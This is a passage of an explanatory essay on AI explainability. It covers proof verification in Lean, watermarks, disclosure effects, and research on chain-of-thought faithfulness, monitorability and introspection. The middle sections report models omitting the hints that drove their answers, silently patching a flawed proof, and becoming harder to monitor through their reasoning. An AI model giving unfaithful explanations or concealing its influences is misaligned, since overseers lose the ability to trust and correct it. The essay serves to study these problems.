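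The h-index is the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Anyone with a list of the papers and their citation counts can work it out in minutes. But 20 papers give an h-index of 20 whether each has 20 citations or 2,000, and Robbins (2025) notes in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that people disagree about whether the index is a good sign of future academic performance. A hiring committee can know exactly how the number was calculated and still not know what to conclude about the candidate. Users of a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends can likewise see how it produced an output without knowing what to conclude from it.

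### A counterexample that anyone can check

Mathematics has the clearest examples of hidden workings with a transparent result. A *polynomial map* turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, inputs that are close enough together always have different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture held that inputs far apart must also have different outputs, so anyone who knew an output could work back to the input.

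On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that disproves it. The announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new numbers:

$$\begin{aligned} F_1 &= (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{aligned}$$

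To check it, start with the input (0, 0, −1/4). Almost every term vanishes, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now try (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, and the three outputs are

$$-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14, \qquad -\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0, \qquad 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$$

Two different inputs have the same output, so nobody can work back from the output to the input. Showing that the Jacobian determinant is never zero takes more algebra, but it is routine. Every term that contains a variable cancels, which leaves −2.

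The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls checking the counterexample an "extremely quick verification" of something that looks like "a massive miracle". For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must vanish. The map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so Tao thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

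In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen object that AI systems generally give no explanation for their answers. Their paper explains which terms appear in the counterexample's map, but not the coefficients. Tao's post goes further, explaining the counterexample as a version of polynomial multiplication rewritten in three variables. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same cubic. A small change to the inputs cannot turn one factor into another, so nearby inputs still have different outputs. Tao can show by calculation that rewriting the multiplication in three variables works, but has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

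This explains why the map works, but not how Claude Fable found it. Someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true needs neither explanation.

### What a proof checker guarantees

The reported proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is unusually quick to check. The conjecture, from the late 2000s, implies that a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that it had a proof. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, completed the proof on the third day of a run.

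Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, had reason to be careful because he had blogged in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong. When he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the new proof, but he believed it because a program called Lean had certified it and human experts had worked through and understood it. Four of those experts had already written a more readable version.

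Lean is a *proof assistant*. A human or AI writes a proof as code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows the rules of logic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions cannot be wrong unless the checker is wrong. Lean can also list every assumption a proof relies on. The check does not depend on how the author found the proof, so people can have excellent reason to believe a result from a system whose workings are completely opaque.

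But the guarantee covers only the statement in the code. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* cautions that Lean cannot establish whether this is the statement its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena blog, 2026). Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a plausible translation of Fermat's Last Theorem, "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*", is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

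An error that makes a formal statement false does no lasting harm, because nobody can get a proof of a false statement past a sound kernel. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately introduced such an error in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equality with a subtraction of this kind, and the primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 up. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, which was valid but did not prove the Goldbach conjecture.

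Someone therefore has to read the statement, which is usually much less work than reading the proof but can still be a lot. The company Axiom recently announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose known proofs run to thousands of pages. By Buzzard's count, its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Readers also have to check which theorem the code proves. Of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, and for about 38 of those the code did not contain the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed so.

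Even when a formal statement is correct and its proof is valid, the proof in ordinary language may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a true claim about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the right factors without mentioning the error, and Lean accepted the result. The researchers found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where one written estimate is stronger than the version in the code. They do not say that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code cannot show that it is right.

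The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. It passed Lean's kernel and an older version of Nanoda, an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traced this to unrelated bugs in the two programs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and questioned whether such checkers are worthwhile. Two days later de Moura, who created Lean, gave good evidence that they are. A search with a specialised AI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and Nanoda caught all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de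 Moura, 2026) describes the four extra kernels that Lean now includes, one of which comes with a proof that it is consistent.

Aaronson (2026) observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by late November 2026 nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. A certificate is thus very strong evidence once someone has read the statement. But checking is harder for people without powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he could only run the check after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

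### Checking a proof and surveying it

Philosophers began to worry about proofs that people cannot read long before AI wrote any. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to a finite list of cases and had a computer check them, which no human could have done by hand. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes their account of what a reader faces: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, 400 microfiche pages, and some 1,200 hours of computer time.

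The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians accept as a proof. They can normally *survey* a proof, which means reading it from beginning to end and seeing for themselves that the conclusion follows. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. Mathematicians accepted it because they believed that the program was right and the machine had run it properly, and those are facts about the physical world. As *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) summarises it, Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem lets an empirical element into mathematics.

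A 2005 check in a proof assistant removed most of the doubt about the program, but the proof was no easier to survey. The gap between checking a proof and surveying it has since grown much wider. In November 2026 Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) predicts that certified proofs will become abundant while human understanding lags far behind.

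In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified by the proof assistant Lean, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. This standard is too strict for most purposes. Mathematicians have long used theorems whose proofs they never read, relying on referees who sometimes miss errors, and Lean's kernel checks more reliably than referees do whether each step follows. But Friedman is right that verification does not give anyone the understanding needed to teach the idea or use it on another problem.

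It does not tell people what a theorem implies, either. After PSI's announcement, the computer science professor Pedro Domingos misreported what the proof meant, though its correctness was not in doubt. He told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the proof rules out one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers.

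### Results that nobody can check in time

Decisions about loans, jobs and parole have no equivalent of a proof checker. Robbins divides AI outputs by whether people can verify them without relying on the system. Anyone can look at a picture to see whether it shows a cat, and a biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous. In a game, the result shows how well the system played. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked strange or even bad to experts, but as the game went on they saw that it was brilliant.

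Robbins calls other outputs *non-verifiable*. If software picks someone as the best candidate for a job, no test can confirm that the choice was right, because even if that person does well, someone the employer rejected might have done better. Robbins also puts generated text in this group, because its success depends on what the user wants from it. Readers can still verify the factual claims in a text, including those in the reasoning a chatbot displays before its answer, but this would not show whether that reasoning produced the answer.

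Robbins argues from this distinction that post-hoc explanations such as SHAP have no ethical value. If a doctor can order a biopsy, she does not need to know which edge pattern led the software to suspect cancer. If no test exists, people have to judge the reasons for the decision, and SHAP gives only an uncertain translation of them. SHAP might show that a lender's model relied on race, but the model probably never received race as an input. The model may instead rely on a combination of address, name and other facts that nobody would recognise as a substitute for race. Like Rudin, Robbins would avoid black-box models wherever people need to interpret the decision.

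The argument works better for hiring than for medicine. Doctors order a biopsy when the software flags a mole. But if it classifies a cancerous mole as harmless, the patient may well go home without a biopsy because nobody has a reason to check the output, and the error goes unnoticed until the cancer has grown. A hospital could find some of these errors by having specialists re-examine a random sample of the moles that the software classified as harmless.

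Risk scores do not fit neatly into either group. Suppose a defendant's score implies a 30% chance of rearrest within two years. The judge has to decide today, and even the eventual outcome won't show whether the score was right, because a 30% chance is compatible with either result. People can check the score's *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match what actually happens. If the score is well calibrated, about 300 of every 1,000 people with this score should be rearrested within two years, though chance could easily put the count anywhere from about 270 to 330. Good calibration is a reason to take the number seriously, but it does not show that 30% is the right figure for this defendant, who may differ from the others in ways the score ignores.

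Calibration is also hard to measure when the score affects the outcome. A defendant in jail cannot commit a burglary, and an applicant denied a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. Intensive care similarly made asthma look protective in the pneumonia records. A bank can publish repayment rates for the applicants it approved, but it has to estimate the rates for those it rejected, or lend to a few of them to find out.

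### Where an output came from

When people cannot check an output themselves, its origin helps them decide how far to rely on it. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood, but a realistic generated picture of one is not. Readers of a written claim may want to know who or what wrote it and what sources it is based on. A link to a source that supports the claim is more useful than the writer's identity, because readers can follow the link and check the claim.

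The simplest way to show that AI made something is a visible label. It works only if the publisher is honest, and anyone can crop it out of a picture. A camera or image generator can instead attach a digitally signed record of how a file was made and who edited it. The signature exposes any tampering with the record, but a screenshot of the picture does not include the record.

A *watermark* puts the signal into the content itself. In a design for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a hidden rule divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, differently at each step, and makes the model somewhat more likely to choose green ones. Readers notice nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count. If half the vocabulary is green, then about half the tokens in ordinary text will be green by chance. For a text with *n* tokens, *g* of them green, the test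 is

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

A text with 130 green tokens out of 200 has a *z* of 4.2, and fewer than one ordinary text in 50,000 would score that high. A text with 13 green tokens out of 20 has the same share but a *z* of only 1.3, which more than one ordinary text in ten would reach, so short texts are hard to identify. Rewording a long text also removes much of the signal, because the new words are not chosen by the watermark's rule. The developer has to build the watermark in, so people who run an open model on their own computers can leave it out.

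A detected watermark is good evidence that a machine produced a text, but a missing one is very weak evidence that a person did. Legal duties to label AI content do not change this, because the people most determined to deceive will ignore them. None of these methods shows whether the content is true, since both chatbots and people can write accurate or false summaries.

Labels can also reduce trust in people who use them honestly. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) compared trust in people who disclosed using AI with trust in people who did not. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (2025). The tasks ranged from writing messages to analysis and art, and the people being judged included supervisors, subordinates and professors. Disclosure lowered trust every time.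 The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller drop among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when users disclosed it themselves. People who expect to be found out therefore do better to disclose, but those who think exposure unlikely have a reason to keep quiet. The experiments measured trust, not the quality of the work, so they cannot show whether the drop was a mistake. For example, students are right to trust AI grades less if AI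 grades essays badly.

Disclosure may also lead people to check outputs more, which matters more for transparency than whether they like what they learn. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested labels on news articles and found that a one-line note about AI use did not reduce readers' trust, while a detailed one did. Both notes made readers more likely to check the article's sources, and the detailed one had the stronger effect. About two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version.

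## When a system's stated reasons differ from its workings

When a user asks a chatbot how it reached an answer, it usually gives a clear explanation. This explanation comes from the same network, is generated in the same way as the answer, and can be wrong in the same ways. Users can easily mistake it for a view of the system's workings.

Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is a correct way to add the numbers, but the attribution graph for the exchange showed the same separate paths as the graph for the sum alone, with no sign of carrying.

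Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. It learned to add through many small changes to its weights that made correct answers more likely, and nobody showed it a method. Developers also train models on ratings of their replies. A rater can tell whether an explanation is clear and correct, but not whether it describes what happened in the network.

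A true report is possible because the network's attention layers can carry information from the tokens where it did the sum to the tokens where it explains the sum. But the model would have to learn to use that information in its explanation, and ordinary training does little to reward this.

### Planting a hint

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the result, whether or not the reasoning it describes is correct. The account of carrying describes correct arithmetic but is unfaithful, while a faithful explanation could describe a terrible reason for a decision.

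Most research on faithfulness concerns the *chain of thought*, the text in which a language model reasons step by step before it answers. Researchers can rarely see the workings well enough to compare them with this text, so they usually look for inconsistencies in what the model does. The most common test plants a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is B.
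3. If the answer changes to B, assume that the hint caused the change, since nothing else in the question is different.
4. Read the chain of thought. If it argues for B without mentioning the professor, count it as unfaithful.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. It excludes cases where the model ignores the hint, because there is no influence to report.

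Recent work builds on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025), which put six types of hint into questions from two standard tests, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought, which didn't acknowledge the hint, tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking argument was no sign of honesty. Chen and colleagues also found that training models with rewards for correct final answers made them somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

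### What newer models do

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, some of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each type of hint, and the hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Hints in words changed the answer to the hinted one about a third of the time, in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought relied openly on the hint. It did in 69.7% of the cases, but the rate depended heavily on the hint:

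| What the hint said | Changed answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

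The models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules most often and hints that involved social pressure least often. This is a problem for ordinary users, who rarely paste in a stolen answer key but often mention what they or an expert think.

Faithfulness varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. In both same-company pairs that Young compares, the newer model did better than the older one. Faithfulness rose from 74.8% to 89.9% for DeepSeek's models and from 56.3% to 68.3% for Alibaba's Qwen models, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

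DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the original study and 74.8% in Young's, although it is nominally the same model, so the difference between 25% and 70% doesn't show that models in general have improved by that much. Young's hints are more explicit, which probably makes them easier to mention. The company may have updated the model between the studies, and Young's judge may have applied a looser standard.

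The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. Young also used a method that first searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. This method put overall faithfulness at 82.6%, and faithfulness for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Suppose a chain of thought notes that a professor favours B, promises to work the problem out independently, and then produces a bad argument for B. A word search counts this as faithful, while a judge who asks whether the argument admits to relying on the professor does not. Even a mention of the professor's view is useful to a user, because it shows where the answer might have come from.

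The test can also err in the other direction and count faithful explanations as unfaithful. If a model is about equally likely to give either of two answers, it may switch to the hinted one by chance without mentioning the hint.

A user who reads only the final answer learns much less than one who also reads the chain of thought. By a rough word count, Young found that the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the answer shown to the user in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. So if a bank's staff see only a model's recommendation, they may miss an influence that appears in its chain of thought.

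### Unfaithful reasoning without a trick

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models give their real reasons when answering ordinary questions, without hints or other tricks. One warning sign is a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions. It might say yes when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and yes again when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube, citing different supporting facts each time. Either argument could persuade someone who saw only that one, but together they suggest that something else, perhaps a leaning towards "yes", decided the answer. Models trained to reason at length did this less than others, but still did it.

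In a few cases, researchers have directly compared a chain of thought with the model's internal workings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning included finding the square root of 64, and the researchers found an internal feature for that step, so the reasoning was faithful on that point. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

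This is more direct evidence than a hint test because it shows how the misleading steps arose. But it covers only a handful of problems, and the tracing method misses most of what a model does. Finding no trace of a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding a chain of features leading back from the hint.

### Reasoning that the model needs

The chain of thought still has value, because on hard problems it can be part of how the model reaches its answer. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to output something. That is enough to add 36 and 59, but generally not to multiply two ten-digit numbers. The model can get around this limit by writing down partial results and reading them back as input, much as a person uses paper. If someone altered one of those partial results, the final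 answer would probably change.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. How much the final answer depended on the text varied greatly between tasks. The hint experiments, in which the question gives away an answer, probably show written reasoning at its least reliable, because the model can copy that answer without working anything out.

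People who oversee AI systems need *monitorability*, but they may not need complete faithfulness. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) takes monitorability to be how well someone can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. If the chain of thought behind a loan recommendation includes a remark that the applicant's postcode looks risky, an auditor can act on it even if the rest of the text is unfaithful. As with watermarks, the absence of a signal is much weaker evidence than its presence. If the text never mentions the postcode, the auditor cannot conclude that it played no part.

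*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, similarly argues that reading chains of thought is an imperfect way to catch misbehaviour, like every other known method, but promising enough to deserve investment. It also warns that the opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs.

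### Whether written reasoning is becoming less informative

If written reasoning is informative because models need it, it should become less informative as they need it less. OpenAI's 2026 study measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how far they can control what their written reasoning looks like when asked to. Either ability would make the text a poorer guide to the model's workings.

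Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without writing anything down, and some design changes also improved this unwritten reasoning. Later training by trial and reward could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and so could training on text generated by other models. The researchers conclude that scaling up models will make them harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Their two measures are imperfect, as they acknowledge, because a model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its real reasoning.

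The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Developers may be able to push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. They measure this as *mutual information*, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

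$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here *C* is the chain of thought, *Y* is the output, *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and *H(Y | C)* is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If a model is equally likely to recommend "approve" or "reject", *H(Y)* is one bit. Reading the chain of thought removes the whole bit if it always reveals which recommendation will follow, and none of it if it fits both equally well.

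The researchers tried this on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. In models without that problem, unsafe responses became easier to predict from the reasoning. This is encouraging, but reasoning can be informative about the output without being faithful. A chain of thought with a smooth argument for B makes the answer B easy to predict, even if the professor's opinion caused it. Similarly, ProPublica's formula predicted COMPAS scores well without showing how COMPAS worked.

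### What models can report about themselves

Some researchers ask directly whether models can *introspect*, or detect and report their own internal states. Claude 3.5 Haiku has at least a crude mechanism for registering whether it has the information to answer a question. Lindsey and colleagues found features, active by default, that lead the model to say it cannot answer. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

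According to Anthropic, the same failure can happen naturally when a model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The model's "I don't know" therefore depends partly on whether something seems familiar. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) notes that people use a similar shortcut, and that their sense of what they have memorised can come from familiarity rather than from the memory itself.

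Other experiments test whether a model has information about itself that an outsider could not get. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two with opposite results. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

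The result closest to an explanation of a decision comes from Plunkett and colleagues, as summarised by Singh and colleagues. They trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different factors, much as a bank might train a model to count income heavily and debts lightly. The models then reported those weights fairly accurately without having been told them. Plunkett and colleagues caution that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happened.

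The best-known experiments alter a model's internal state and test whether it can detect the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found patterns of activity that represent particular concepts, added one of them to the model's activity, and asked the model about its state. The conversation never mentioned the concept, so the model could not get the answer from the text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best and could sometimes report that something had been added and name the concept. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

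Singh and colleagues doubt that a model's reports of tampering count as introspection. In Lindsey's experiment, every altered state was also unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal state directly. Four open models often reported tampering in this condition too, even when told to distinguish the two. The researchers could not test the Claude models, because outsiders cannot alter their internal states. They also point out that a trivial program could report tampering whenever the model's total activity passed some threshold, which nobody would call self-knowledge.

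Singh and colleagues found an even simpler problem with another kind of experiment. Researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by the activity each caused inside a model, and had shown that the model could learn to predict the groups. But a simple classifier given only the sentences predicted the groups at least as well. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on an arbitrary pattern of activity unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group.

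Some evidence does link a model's reports to its internal workings. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's internal state while keeping the visible text the same, and the model's reports changed accordingly. It also identified internal components that affect whether the model reports a change and where in the text it locates that change. Singh and colleagues had asked for this kind of evidence from inside the network. But when Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran many of the experiments on a wide range of models, the results were "fairly messy". Shiller found that other factors could account for much of the apparent self-knowledge, and argues that companies with access to the strongest models must now show that theirs are different.

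Even on a generous reading, these are reports that something is present or out of place. Apart from Plunkett and colleagues' weights, they do not come close to explaining why a model recommended rejecting a loan. A bank should not give an applicant a model's own explanation as the reason for the decision unless it has checked that explanation by other means.

### People misreport their reasons too

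People's stated reasons can also differ from what influenced their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

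Language models can also give reasons that leave out what influenced their answers. In 2023 experiments, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which the correct answer to every example question was listed first. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions too, and the reasoning they wrote out did not mention its position.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation also resembles the one for Claude's account of addition. They argued that people often cannot observe what caused their behaviour, so they offer a reason that sounds plausible given what people generally believe. Shoppers draw on the belief that people choose stockings for their quality, and Claude draws on training text that describes people doing sums by carrying. Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people are always wrong about their reasons, and a similar error does not show that a similar process produced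 it. But the parallel undermines the assumption that a fluent explanation must come from self-observation. People make this assumption about each other as well as about machines, and it is part of the complaint that critics hold machines to a double standard.

A model's stated reasons are much easier to test than a person's. A loan officer who has seen an applicant's postcode cannot forget it and decide again, but a bank can give a language model the same application a thousand times with different postcodes, count how often the recommendation changes, and compare the result with the reasons the model gave.

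## How opacity gives people false beliefs about a system

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot how compound interest works and gets a clear, correct explanation. The customer then asks what a loan of 10,000 euros will cost in total and accepts the figure without checking it. This would be reasonable with a human adviser, because people who can explain compound interest can usually calculate it, but a chatbot that explains it correctly may still get the calculation wrong.

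An *epistemic misunderstanding* is a false belief about what a system does, knows or can do. Opacity leads to such beliefs because users see only outputs and fill in the rest from something familiar, usually another person. The comparison often works, so they have little reason to doubt it. Then they apply it to a case where the system differs from a person, and they can't tell from the output that the comparison fails.

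### A wolf detector that detected snow

When a person keeps getting the right answers, we assume they have learned the task. But a machine learning model may have learned a shortcut that happens to work on the examples so far. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether people would notice such a shortcut. They deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

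The researchers showed ten of the classifier's results to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight results were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students answered again after seeing the same photographs with explanations from LIME, the post-hoc method the paper proposed, which highlighted the parts of each picture that led to the result.

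| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Both mistakes suggested that the classifier relied on snow, yet 15 students with training in the subject did not mention it at first. The explanations helped a great deal, though the sample was small and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The test was also easy, because the fault lay in where the classifier looked, which a highlighted picture shows at once. As with the dog photograph that Rudin discusses, the highlighting would not have revealed a mistake in how the classifier used the animal's face.

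A classifier can also score well on a test by relying on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained another classifier to tell online messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It was right about 94.0% of the messages set aside for testing but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects, where guessing would score 50%. It relied on details such as authors' names. A second version, trained without many of these details, scored lower on the messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test score would have meant picking the worse classifier. People recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, were good at picking the better one once they could compare explanations. Others improved the worse classifier by crossing out words that looked irrelevant, in rounds that took each person under four minutes.

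Information about how a system works can therefore correct this kind of false belief, at least when the error is as easy to recognise as this one. Far fewer people would have spotted the problem with the asthma rule.

### How likely an answer is to be right

People judge each other's certainty partly by how they talk, and they judge language models the same way. But a model also has a numerical measure of confidence that users rarely see. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and these probabilities track its accuracy fairly well. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared these probabilities with how confident people were in the model's answers when they saw only its text.

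The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers. For each one, they estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers then measured two things. *Calibration error* is the average distance between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Each *m* is a group of answers with similar confidence ratings, *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in the group, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose someone rates 20 answers. They give ten a 90% chance of being right, and six are right. They give the other ten a 60% chance, and five are right. The error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.2.

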